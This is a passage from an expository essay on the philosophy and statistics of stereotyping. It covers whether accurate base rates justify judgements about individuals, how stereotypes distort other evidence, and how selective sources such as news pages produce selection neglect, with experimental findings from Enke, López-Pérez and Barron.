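If something still seems wrong, Gardiner looks for the fault in the consultant's wider understanding. He may think that women belong in junior jobs, or he may regret that the firm promotes so few of them. This is plausible, and it explains why a prejudiced person doesn't become less prejudiced by collecting more evidence for a true statistic. But Gardiner also counts a mistaken view of what a difference between groups means as an error about evidence. This makes the category so wide that it is hard to imagine a case that could show her to be wrong, and a critic may suspect that her judgements about evidence rest partly on moral ones.

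### Extending a statistic too far

An accurate statistic can still be a poor guide to cases outside the ones it came from. Nelson Goodman called a generalisation *projectible* if past cases that fit it are a reason to expect new ones to fit it too. His best-known example uses an invented word, "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Only the first gives a sensible prediction about emeralds examined later.

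*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) applies the distinction to beliefs about groups. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unstated, of where else it would hold. That idea can be wrong even if the statistic is accurate, as when a customer assumes that a courier firm's December figures also hold in June.

Munton likewise argues that a belief about an unseen person is justified only if the statistic extends to that person's circumstances. People often misjudge how far social statistics extend, so their predictions can be unjustified even when the figures are accurate. According to Gardiner, Munton recommended in an early draft of the paper that people know what explains a statistic, because this helps to show where the statistic applies. At the Cosmos Club, the usual mixture of members and attendants explained the ratio. On an evening when a black member was giving a party,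 some of the other black people in the building may have been his guests, and the usual figure would then have been too high.

One objection is that the woman in the plain-clothes version has an accurate statistic for that particular evening. Munton could accept this, since she describes a flaw that is common but need not be present in every case. Her diagnosis then explains much of what is wrong with everyday stereotyping but doesn't solve the simplified puzzle.

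Stegenga describes one especially harmful way of extending a statistic too far, which is to mistake the effect of people's circumstances for part of their nature. His example is Andrei, a soldier who has spent five years fighting in eastern Ukraine and now wants a quiet life at home. "Andrei is violent" is true as a description of what he has recently done, but false if it means he is disposed to violence. Likewise, most black men at the club were staff because of whom the club had admitted and hired, not because of anything about black men. Someone who overlooks this may also expect a black man at a university or hospital to be staff.

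But a frequency can be useful for prediction even if it reflects nobody's nature. Stegenga agrees that being a paperback is not in the nature of books, yet most books are paperbacks, and it is reasonable to expect the next one to be a paperback if nothing has changed. His diagnosis therefore applies more to what the woman may believe about black men in general than to her guess about one man in that building. He also concedes that there is no precise scale for how deeply rooted a feature must be before a stereotype about it counts as true.

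Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, suggests that people may even have a good reason to neglect some base rates, one that concerns knowledge rather than morality. Matching beliefs to the evidence helps us know how things are, but it can make it harder to know how they could be. For instance, if members of the club always expect a black man to be an attendant, they may find it harder to recognise how easily the club could have had many black members. This is a reason not to let the base rate dominate one's thinking, although the rate remains just as useful for guessing whether a black man at the club is an attendant.

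### How a true stereotype can distort other evidence

The woman's fault may also lie in how the statistic affected her view of Franklin. Katherine Puddifoot's *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* argues that people who apply even an accurate stereotype become likely to misread other evidence about the person. Her main example is Alexandra Wilson, a black barrister in England whom people at court repeatedly mistook for a defendant. White men are over-represented among British barristers, especially senior ones. But when Wilson tried to enter a courtroom to represent a client, people repeatedly told her to leave and wait for an usher, as a defendant would have to.

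Puddifoot draws on psychological research to list six ways in which this can happen. Someone who associates barristers with white men may:

- remember a black woman's performance in court selectively, for example recalling her slips better than her successes;
- read ambiguous behaviour, such as walking into a courtroom, as fitting the stereotype;
- see her as more like other black women, and less like other barristers, than she is;
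- put a small mistake down to who she is when lack of time or support explains it better;
- overlook other facts about her, such as her education;
- give her too little credit for what she says.

In the real Franklin case, his suit should have reduced the probability that he was an attendant from 95% to 16%. But suppose the woman expected an attendant so strongly that she mistook the suit for a smart uniform, and treated it as only twice as likely on a member as on an attendant. Her estimate would have fallen only to about 90%. Race would have influenced her judgement twice, first through the statistic and then through how she interpreted his clothes. The participants who saw too few dots for "green" people and too many for "orange" ones made this kind of error.

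Gendler had also argued that people lose accuracy whether or not they stereotype, but Puddifoot thinks she was partly wrong about how this happens. One of Gendler's examples was *stereotype threat*, in which people do worse at a task because they are aware of a stereotype about their group. Puddifoot points out that this can happen to people who don't hold the stereotype. In her version of the dilemma, people who use a true stereotype risk misjudging individuals, while people who don't use it may neglect base rates and put mental effort into suppressing the association.

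In *Stereotyping*, Puddifoot criticises a simpler rule, which she attributes to Lee Jussim and his colleagues. The rule is that a stereotype improves judgement if it is accurate and the evidence about the individual is ambiguous. For example, if a woman in Alaska and another in New York each report that it is cold, we should guess that Alaska is colder. Puddifoot accepts that this can work, but only if the stereotype comes to mind when it is relevant and does not distort how we interpret other evidence. In her view, the stereotype that links black Americans with crime is often not even accurate. In one survey, 95% of respondents asked to picture a drug user imagined a black person, although black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate. Gendler's argument about crime statistics therefore does little to justify the stereotypes people actually hold.

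In *How Stereotypes Deceive Us*, Puddifoot argued that people may often judge individuals better if they hold a false but egalitarian belief, for example that women are as likely as men to have scientific expertise in a society where they are not. In a symposium on the book, Federico Picinali and Federico José Arena objected that egalitarian beliefs can distort evidence too. Puddifoot agrees in *Replies to Contributors* (2025), but thinks the risk is usually smaller because many of the distortions come from sorting people into contrasting groups. Experiments are needed to test this claim, and whether it holds probably depends on the belief.

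Jennifer Saul objected that nobody can know all the ways a belief disposes someone to respond to evidence, so it would be hard to praise or blame people for those dispositions. Puddifoot replies that people can still check for likely effects, for instance by asking why they noticed one fact about a colleague and not another. She concedes more to another of Saul's points, that how a stereotype affects someone depends on their other beliefs. Two people may hold the same belief about women in science, but only one may misjudge female scientists. Puddifoot now thinks we should assess a stereotype together with the person's other beliefs.

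Picinali also defended moral encroachment against Puddifoot's charge that it is too simple, pointing out that the moral stakes can lower the standard of evidence as well as raise it. Suppose that treating a disease early does a hundred units of good, and treating a healthy patient does one unit of harm. By the formula used for the coat check, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1/101, or about 1%. A stereotype that links the patient's group with the disease might then be enough to act on. Puddifoot replied that a model with a yes-or-no answer hides how acting on a stereotype can bring benefits and serious harms at once. Both points could apply to the same patient. The doctor could be right to treat the patient by Picinali's calculation, and Puddifoot's warning would still apply to how the doctor interprets the patient's other symptoms.

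### Epistemic risk and the starting point

Babic and Johnson King try to escape Gendler's dilemma by arguing that rationality permits a fairer inference as well as the unfair one. In their example, you read about a survey of 500 women who work at universities, of whom 150 are faculty and 350 are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at your local university. Must you think there is only a 30% chance that she will be on the faculty?

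Babic and Johnson King's argument uses the formula for combining a prior with a sample. If your prior is Beta(a, b), your estimate for Mary should be (150 + a)/(500 + a + b). For your estimate always to match the rate in the sample, a and b would both have to be zero. But Beta(0, 0) isn't a probability distribution, because its total is infinite and can't be scaled to 1. You therefore have to start from some prior, and they hold that more than one prior is rational.

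They propose that the choice can reflect a person's attitude to *epistemic risk*, or how bad they consider each kind of error. For example, a forecaster may reasonably think it worse to give a low probability to a tornado that comes than a high probability to one that doesn't. If both errors seem equally bad to you, the safest estimate before you have any evidence is 50%, because it is equally far from the truth either way. If you think it worse to underestimate a woman's chance of being on the faculty, the safest estimate is higher. The table compares a flat prior with their more reluctant example, Beta(300, 100), for surveys of different sizes.

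| Women in the survey | On the faculty | Estimate for Mary, flat prior | Estimate for Mary, Beta(300, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 31% | 70% |
| 500 | 150 | 30% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 33% |

With the survey of 500, the reluctant reader thinks Mary is as likely as not to be on the faculty. With more evidence, this reader's estimate also approaches 30%, so Babic and Johnson King aren't recommending that anyone ignore evidence for moral reasons. They also warn against too much reluctance, because someone who can't bear to think that Mary is an administrative assistant implies that there is something wrong with being one.

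The weakness of the example is that someone whose prior is Beta(300, 100) is almost sure, before seeing any evidence, that between 70% and 80% of these women are on the faculty. A wish to avoid underestimating women might justify a higher starting estimate, but it is much less clear that it justifies such certainty. A weaker prior with the same average, Beta(3, 1), would give an estimate of 30% after the survey of 500. Babic and Johnson King answer a related worry by pointing out that a flat prior isn't neutral either, since it treats both errors as equally bad. They leave open which priors are too extreme to be rational.

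Babic and Johnson King's proposal helps less in the Cosmos Club case, because Franklin was one of the 40 men the statistic described, whereas Mary wasn't in the survey. They accept that in such a case, if nothing distinguishes one member of the group from another, the estimate must match the group's rate. They reply that this almost never happens in real life, because we always learn something else about the people we meet. That is true of the actual Franklin, whose suit distinguished him, but not of the plain-clothes version.

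### Motives for calling discrimination rational

Babic and Johnson King also want to answer prejudiced people who claim to be just facing the facts. In *The Motives Underlying Stereotype-Based Discrimination Against Members of Stigmatized Groups* (2010), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Victoria Brescoll and the philosopher Edouard Machery argue that people who judge individuals by stereotypes often have motives other than accuracy, such as justifying existing inequalities.

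Such motives can't show that an inference is bad. Given the same figures on theft, a customer who hates firm A and one with no opinion of it should assign its couriers the same probability of stealing. But a motive can be a reason to distrust someone's account of the evidence. Someone who quotes crime rates when they count against a group he dislikes, but insists on judging individuals when those rates count against his own group, is choosing statistics to support the conclusions he wants. Even if every figure he quotes is accurate, he has probably left out others that matter. The waiter who believes only flattering things about his customers shows that good motives don't guarantee accuracy either.

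### Where the diagnoses disagree

The woman at the Cosmos Club may have committed several of these faults at once, by treating a guess as settled, misreading Franklin's suit because of what she expected, and thinking that black men naturally did such work. Gardiner and her opponents can agree that the faults Munton, Stegenga and Puddifoot describe are mistakes. They disagree about whether moral stakes can affect what the evidence justifies. Basu, Schroeder and Moss believe they can, and Gardiner denies it.

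The views differ on the plain-clothes version, if the woman knows that 38 of the 40 black men are attendants and has no other clue. The actual event can't settle the disagreement, because nearly everyone can agree that she should have noticed that Franklin wasn't in uniform.

| View | Believing outright that he is an attendant | Thinking that he is probably an attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action is wrong | Justified | Justified |
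| Gardiner | Unjustified, because it goes beyond the evidence | Justified, if she will readily change her mind |
| Basu and Schroeder | Unjustified, because the stakes are too high | Disputed |
| Moss | Unjustified | Unjustified if she loses sight of the chance that he is an exception |
| Bolinger | Unjustified, unless she would discover a mistake before it did harm | Can be justified |
| Babic and Johnson King | No verdict, since they discuss only probabilities | Required, at 95% |

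On most of these views, she must not assume that Franklin is an attendant, though the reasons differ. The views agree much less on whether she wrongs him by privately thinking it likely. If she keeps the other 5% in mind and looks for someone else to ask, Franklin will never know what she thought. Moss may still find fault with her, but in Gardiner's view she has only followed the evidence.

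## How a selective source changes the rate people see

In the Cosmos Club puzzle, the woman was assumed to know how many of the black men there were attendants. People seldom know such a figure, so they estimate it from a sample, often one that someone else has selected. Simple algebra shows how much this selection distorts the rate they see.

Suppose a customer follows a local news page that covers couriers. Let p be the true share of thieves at a firm with N couriers. Let s be the chance that the page features a given thief, and t the chance that it features a given honest courier. These chances are the couriers' *inclusion probabilities*. On average, the page will feature N × p × s thieves and N × (1 − p) × t honest couriers. Dividing the number of thieves by the number of honest couriers gives the odds that a featured courier is a thief:

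observed odds = true odds × (s / t)

The distortion doesn't depend on the size of the firm or the overall amount of coverage. A page that features 40% of thieves and 2% of honest couriers distorts the rate as much as one that features 4% and 0.2%, because each is 20 times as likely to feature a thief as an honest courier. Here is how the first page would change the rate people see at the two firms from earlier, if each had 10,000 couriers.

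| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves at the firm | 200 | 50 |
| Honest couriers at the firm | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| Thieves on the page | 80 | 20 |
| Honest couriers on the page | 196 | 199 |
| True rate of theft | 2% | 0.5% |
| Rate among couriers on the page | 29% | 9% |

Researchers use the term *selection neglect* for treating a sample like this as if it were random. A customer who did so would think that more than a quarter of firm A's couriers steal.

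Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, proves the same formula for economic news. He contrasts news with official statistics, which governments normally publish whatever the figures are. His example of news is a Bloomberg Television segment that reports the shares whose prices moved most that day. A viewer who hears only that the segment mentioned a company can infer that its share price probably moved a lot.

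The formula has the same form as the earlier one for evidence about a courier, because being featured on the page is evidence about him. If all the customer knows about a courier from firm A is that the page has featured him, the probability that he is a thief is 29%. It is a mistake to apply that figure to tomorrow's courier, because the firm's rota chose him, not the page. If the customer knows that the page has never featured tomorrow's courier, the probability is 1.2%, slightly below the base rate.

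### Comparing two groups through the same source

The page makes the difference between the firms look much larger, at about 20 percentage points instead of 1.5. But the odds ratio (firm A's odds divided by firm B's) stays at about 4.1, because the page multiplies both firms' odds by 20. The table shows the effect of weaker and stronger filters.

| How many times as likely the page is to feature a thief | Firm A | Firm B | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
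|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 9% | 2% | 7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 29% | 9% | 20 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | 34 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 12 | 4.1 |

Whether the page exaggerates the difference between the firms therefore depends on how the customer measures it. With the 20-fold filter, the gap in percentage points grows, but the ratio of firm A's rate to firm B's falls from four to about three. With a very strong filter, almost all employees at both firms seem to be thieves.

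Epidemiologists rely on the odds ratio staying the same when people are selected by outcome. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have a disease and compare them with a sample of people who don't. The share of participants who are ill doesn't measure how common the disease is, because the researchers chose that share. But they can still estimate how the odds of disease differ between, for example, smokers and non-smokers, as long as their choice of healthy participants doesn't depend on who smokes. *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies* sets out the conditions and adds that for rare events the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates themselves. So a customer who knew that the page treated both firms alike could conclude that firm A's couriers are about four times as likely to steal as the other firm's, without knowing either firm's rate.

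### When the filter also depends on the group

At two other firms, C and D, exactly 1% of couriers steal. The page features 2% of the honest couriers at each firm, but 40% of firm C's thieves and only 10% of firm D's, perhaps because the editor once lost a parcel to firm C. This selection multiplies the apparent odds of theft by 20 for firm C and by 5 for firm D, so the customer sees rates of 17% and 5%. Firm C looks more than three times as bad as firm D, even though every story is true and both firms have the same theft rate.

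In general, the observed odds ratio is the true one multiplied by

(inclusion probability of C's thieves × inclusion probability of D's honest couriers) / (inclusion probability of C's honest couriers × inclusion probability of D's thieves)

which here is 4. Anyone who knows these four probabilities can divide by this number to recover the true ratio. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* uses this correction for research on severe COVID-19 that misses patients who never went into hospital.

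A filter of this kind can also reverse a real difference. If the page were 5 times as likely to feature a thief as an honest courier at firm A, but 50 times as likely at firm B, the observed rates would be 9% and 20%, and firm B would look worse even though it is the more honest firm. Covering one group more than another does not by itself distort the observed rates. If an editor wrote ten times as much about both the thieves and the honest couriers at firm C, its observed rate would not change.

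The effect of selection varies in practice. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares smokers' odds of having had a bowel examination with non-smokers'. The odds ratio was 0.69 among everyone in the data and 0.76 among those who had agreed to let researchers link their records, which is a small error. The difference could have reversed if smokers' odds of taking part had been about a third of non-smokers' or lower. Selection that strong may be unlikely in a health survey, but an editor who is hostile to a group could easily apply it when choosing stories.

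### Sources that show only bad events

If the page never features an honest courier, t is zero and the observed rate is 100% for every firm. The customer can still count how many of the thieves come from each firm. If 80 come from firm A and 20 from firm B, and the page is equally likely to feature any thief, then firm A employs about 80% of the thieves at the two firms. Turning that share into a rate takes two more numbers:

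rate in the group = group's share of the cases × total number of cases / size of the group

With 250 thieves in all and 10,000 couriers at firm A, this gives 0.8 × 250/10,000, or 2%. With 2,500 thieves it would give 20%, and the page might look the same. A customer who knows the sizes of the firms but not the total number of thieves can compare the two rates but can't calculate either one. If firm A has 80,000 couriers and firm B has 5,000, the same 80 and 20 thieves imply that firm B's rate is four times firm A's.

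*Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) uses an invented example in which the same observations support different conclusions, depending on how they were selected. Scientists on an island examine twenty animals, all of them small birds with "plaxium blood". If they only had time to catch small birds, they have good evidence that nearly all the island's small birds have plaxium blood (by Laplace's rule, the chance for the next one is 21/22), but they don't know whether other animals have it. If they instead kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium, the absence of lizards and owls is some evidence that those animals lack it. But the scientists have learned nothing about how common it is among small birds, because they may have rejected thousands that tested negative, or none. A page of complaints is selected in this second way, so it doesn't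 show how common the problem is.

### Large groups can supply any number of true examples

In *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) tries to give readers a false impression of a profession using only real news stories. He begins with a long list of cardiologists who performed needless operations for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admits that he chose cardiologists almost at random, after one shouted at him, and that as far as he knows they are no less ethical than anyone else.

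Alexander credits the idea to Alyssa Vance, who called it the "Chinese robber fallacy". There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a critic can point to a million real Chinese robbers. People know to distrust a generalisation from one example, but they find a thousand examples much more convincing. The number of available stories is the size of the group multiplied by the rate. A group of a million people with a yearly rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 true stories a year, or nearly three a day, even though 99.9% of its members do nothing of the kind. One story a day could come from a group of 3,650 people with a yearly rate of 10%, or from 3.65 million with a rate of 0.01%.

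Few people know the size of the groups they read about. Alexander asks readers to imagine judging the rate of police brutality from the cases they have heard of, while believing that the United States has 100,000 police officers. If it has a million, the rate is a tenth of what they thought, and they should feel at least somewhat differently about it. He also cites a 2015 poll in which 58% of likely American voters said there was a "war on police", though that year was on track to have fewer officers shot dead than any year since 1887 except 2013.

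This argument shows only that a large number of stories can't establish whether cardiologists or police officers behave well. It is also weaker for small groups. If someone finds ten different thieves among a firm's fifty couriers, at least 20% of the couriers steal, no matter how hard that person looked.

### More data from the same source

A larger sample usually brings an estimate closer to the true rate, which is 2% here, but a larger sample from the news page brings it closer to 29%. It also makes the customer more confident in that wrong figure. If the page has featured 100 of firm A's couriers, a customer who calculates the usual 95% margin of error will put the rate of theft between about 20% and 38%. If the firm were large enough for the page to feature 10,000, the range would narrow to between about 28% and 30%.

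*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with official records. A survey of Facebook users had about 250,000 responses a week and a margin of error too small to see on a graph, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A survey by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. The official figure was within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

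The researchers explain the difference with a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, σ measures how much people vary, and ρ is the correlation between having the feature and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so with 250,000 responses the square root is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of about 16 percentage points. By April 2021 a random sample of ten people would have been about as accurate as the Facebook survey.

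The selection need not have been extreme to produce this error. If 60% of adults had really had a dose, a 17-point overestimate would mean that vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. Part of the overestimate arose because the survey had too few people without college degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its organisers did not correct for this.

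Comparisons within the survey were also unreliable. In March its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the correlation rose to 0.78 by May. The national error also grew over those months, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found the same problem in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as sex and race, but Trump's voters were still less likely to take part. Before any further weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas estimated his vote only about as accurately as 19 randomly chosen people would have. In Wyoming, 88 respondents were equivalent to about 17 randomly chosen people. The correlation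 between voting for Trump and taking part had changed little since 2016, so Chooi used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures, which cut the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. This correction would fail if the correlation changed.

### What an ideal reasoner does with filtered evidence

An observer who knows how a source selects what it shows can correct for the selection. To test whether people do this, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, drew five balls at a time from an urn and showed participants every red ball but only a tenth of the blue ones. An urn with 40% red balls would look 87% red to them. Someone who knows the rule can recover the true odds of red by dividing the observed odds by ten. Knowing that five balls were drawn makes this even easier, because if only two red balls appear, the other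 three must have been blue.

Often the observer has just a few reports and some idea of how the person making them chose what to report. In Yudkowsky (2007), *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

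| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random, however many there were | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, so a true statement about three heads is strong evidence for tails. Yudkowsky concludes that a listener should update on the statement and also on the fact that this speaker, following some rule, chose to make it.

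Suppose a customer thinks a courier firm's rate of theft is equally likely to be 2% or 0.5%. If the customer picks one of its couriers at random and he turns out to be a thief, the probability of the higher rate rises to 80%. But suppose instead that a columnist searches the whole firm for a thief and writes about one if there is any. If the firm has 10,000 couriers, the columnist would almost certainly find one at either rate, so the column should leave the probability at 50%. If it has 50 couriers, the columnist would find one 64% of the time at the higher rate and 22% at the lower, so the column should raise the probability to 74%.

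It is safe to ignore how a report came about only if the report is equally likely in every situation in which it would be true, as Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*. The Monty Hall puzzle does not meet this condition. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and we can suppose that he would have chosen door 3 half the time. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, although the goat behind door 3 is compatible with both. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely. Even an ideal reasoner needs another method when nobody knows the host's rule, such as those proposed in *Robust Probability Updating* (2015).

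A selective source can still provide useful evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss evidence one dislikes. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so even a paid advocate's success in making a case for a claim is some evidence for it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests comparing the case with the one the same advocate would probably have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. A stronger case than that should raise belief in the claim, and a weaker one should lower it. Suppose the owner of a complaints page about a delivery firm is eager to expose a thieving courier. If thousands of customers have written in over five years and the owner has never posted anything worse than a dented box, the page is good evidence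 that the firm's couriers are honest.

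## Do people allow for what they are not shown?

Someone who knows how a source chooses its cases can correct the rate it suggests, but people may not think to do so. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had participants read a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. They told some readers that this person was typical of people on welfare, and others that he or she was atypical. The story made attitudes towards welfare less favourable in both groups, according to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*. In a second experiment, participants watched an interview with either a humane or an inhumane prison guard. Their opinion of prison guards in general moved towards the guard they had seen, even when the researchers had said he was unusual.

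A reader who knows that a case is atypical should learn very little from it about how common such cases are. But the welfare study measured attitudes, which can't be scored as right or wrong. Readers could also have learned something other than a rate from the story, such as how people abuse the system. To measure selection neglect, researchers need a question with a right answer and participants who understand how the cases they see were selected.

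### An average with some of the numbers missing

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, posed such a question in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They first saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other draw on the same side of 100 as their guess. It hid the draws on the opposite side, except any needed to make up a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start.

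Suppose a participant first sees 130, guesses that the average is above 100, and then sees 110, 150 and 110. The visible draws average 125, but two draws are missing, and they must be below 100 because the computer would otherwise have shown them. A low draw is equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90, so the expected value of each missing draw is 70. The best estimate is therefore (130 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or about 107. This is easier than correcting the odds suggested by a news page, because participants know how many draws are missing and can easily work out their expected value.

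A control group saw the same draws plus a stand-in number for each hidden one (70 for a low draw, 130 for a high one). They had the same information as the main group, but all of it was on the screen. In one of the eight rounds, the visible draws were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130, and the best estimate was 110. The control group's answers averaged 109.8, and the main group's averaged 119.4. In all eight rounds, the main group's average was closer to the naive answer than the control group's was.

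Enke scores each answer on a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is full neglect, meaning the plain average of the visible draws. The main group's average score was 0.49, but few people consistently corrected about halfway. Enke also looked for the approach that best fitted each of the 224 people in this group and two variants of it. For 60% of them, it was either full correction or full neglect. The figure was 87% among the roughly half who stuck to one approach in at least three rounds. The others' answers varied from round to round but still leaned towards neglect.

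In one variant, participants first completed six extra practice rounds and learned the true averages, but they still neglected the hidden draws about as much as the main group did. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing those of two other people who had done the same task, but they mostly kept their own.

### Why people overlook the missing draws

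Most of Enke's participants knew what value to expect for a hidden draw. When asked what ten draws would average if all of them were above 100, or all below, nearly 80% gave the right answer. Enke argues that many neglected the hidden draws because they never thought about them, not because they didn't know how to correct for them, and ran further experiments to test this.

One group saw an on-screen hint to pay attention to the draws that the computer had not shown. The hint didn't explain how to correct for them, but the group's average neglect score was 0.30, compared with 0.50 in a group without the hint, and its median was 0.10 instead of 0.50. Enke estimates that the hint cut neglect by about half. Some neglect remained, so some people probably found the correction itself difficult.

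Another experiment varied how hard the numbers were to average. In the easy version, every low draw was 70 and every high draw was 130. In the harder version, low draws were still 70, but high ones could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150. In both versions, a participant who had guessed "above 100" could be certain that each missing draw was 70, so the correction was equally simple. But the average neglect score was only 0.13 in the easy version and more than 0.2 higher in the harder one. Averaging the more awkward numbers seems to have left people with less attention for the missing draws. Participants spent longer on the harder version, so they weren't just rushing.

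In a third experiment, participants estimated the average of eight draws after seeing four that the computer had picked at random. This sample had no selection bias, but the four hidden draws still mattered because each was worth 100 on average. If the visible draws averaged 120, the best estimate was 110. Many participants again gave the average of the visible draws, and neglect scores were similar to those in the main experiment. Some apparent selection neglect may therefore be a more general habit of leaving out what people cannot see.

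### When nobody explains the filter

Enke's participants knew the rule, but people who read about a group usually don't. López-Pérez and colleagues varied how much participants knew in an urn experiment that showed them every red ball but only a tenth of the blue ones. Each participant's urn was equally likely to contain 10%, 40% or 60% red balls. In each of ten rounds, the participant saw more balls and guessed which urn it was. Even the 10% urn would look about 53% red through this filter, so anyone who ignored the filter would choose the 60% urn far too often.

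| What participants knew | Share of guesses that were "60% red" |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

The right share was about a third. People who knew the rule, including those with little statistical training, came close to that share. Telling people only that some draws were hidden made hardly any difference.

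It is hard to say what participants who didn't know the rule should have guessed. They could not divide the odds by ten without knowing that the number was ten, and López-Pérez and colleagues point out that ignoring the filter is consistent with Bayes's theorem for someone who was nearly certain that the sample was random. But the balls themselves gave participants reason to doubt that it was random. For example, even the reddest urn would produce eighteen or more red balls in a random sample of twenty less than once in 250 times. These participants still grew more confident as such evidence accumulated, and ended up as confident as those who knew the rule.

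People do sometimes suspect a filter without being told the rule. In *Censor Detection*, participants saw a small, selective sample and then built their own picture of the population. When the sample was sparse or had a shape they didn't expect, they added values they had not seen. A model based on simple averaging fitted some of the responses better than a Bayesian model did, so participants did not always correct the sample as an ideal reasoner would. A visible gap in a range of values may be easier to notice than a shortage of blue balls.

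### Learning from other people's successes

Sometimes other people's decisions filter what we see. Only couples who had children can say how happy they are as parents, and only people who started a business can report how it went. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, turned this into an investment game. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice, A, B and C, add up to at least 22. Each investor sees only one of the dice before deciding whether to invest. Investors can also look up how past projects turned out, but only those that somebody invested in.

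Suppose an investor sees an 8 on die A and looks up past projects that also had an 8 on that die. The proportion that succeeded depends on who chose them:

| Past projects in the records | Success rate when die A shows 8 |
|---|---|
| All projects, whether or not anyone invested | 28% |
| Chosen by people who saw die A and wanted at least 8 | 28% |
| Chosen by people who saw die B and wanted at least 8 | 60% |
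| Chosen by people who saw die B and wanted a 10 | 70% |

If earlier investors judged projects by die B, nearly all the projects with a bad B are missing from the records. An investor who overlooks this will think a project with an 8 on die A is more than twice as likely to succeed as it really is. The error grows if the earlier investors were choosier, because their records then look better. It disappears if they judged by die A instead, because the current investor is then comparing projects that passed the same test.

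Barron and colleagues found all three patterns. Participants knew how the dice determined success, but they relied heavily on the records and invested as if they were too optimistic. The bias disappeared when investors could see what had led their predecessors to invest. It grew among naive players when the researchers replaced one in three human players with a computer that did not make this mistake.

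Participants might also overinvest because they like risk, so the researchers ran another experiment in which each participant chose between investments and between lotteries with stated probabilities. One lottery used the probabilities that a fully rational investor would infer from the records, and another used those that someone who ignored selection would infer. The researchers estimated how naive each person's beliefs were by checking which lottery choices their investments resembled. The overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. Simpler rules reduced the error, but much of it remained.

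Financial experience may not prevent this mistake. Barron and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Mercer in which both novice and expert investors failed to allow for the fact that companies advertise only their best-performing mutual funds.

Selection neglect can also lead someone to apply an accurate statistic to the wrong people. Barron and colleagues describe work by Feld and others on hiring in a male-dominated profession. Suppose women in general are less likely than men to have the skills the job needs. The women who apply have chosen this profession, so they may be just as skilled as the men who apply. An employer who forgets that applicants select themselves will judge these women by a stereotype that is true only of women in general.

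### When people do take the filter into account

In other experiments, people draw different conclusions from the same sample depending on how they are told it was selected. Hayes and colleagues showed a hundred students the small birds with "plaxium blood" from the previous section. Half were told that the expedition only had time to sample small birds, and half that it kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The students then estimated how many of ten pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have it. Those who thought the animals had been selected for plaxium gave lower estimates, as an ideal reasoner would.

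Some of the students also learned about five other animals without plaxium blood, such as an eagle and a frog. This greatly lowered the estimates of students who thought the expedition had sampled only small birds. It hardly changed the estimates of the other students, which makes sense because they already had reason to think that other animals lacked plaxium.

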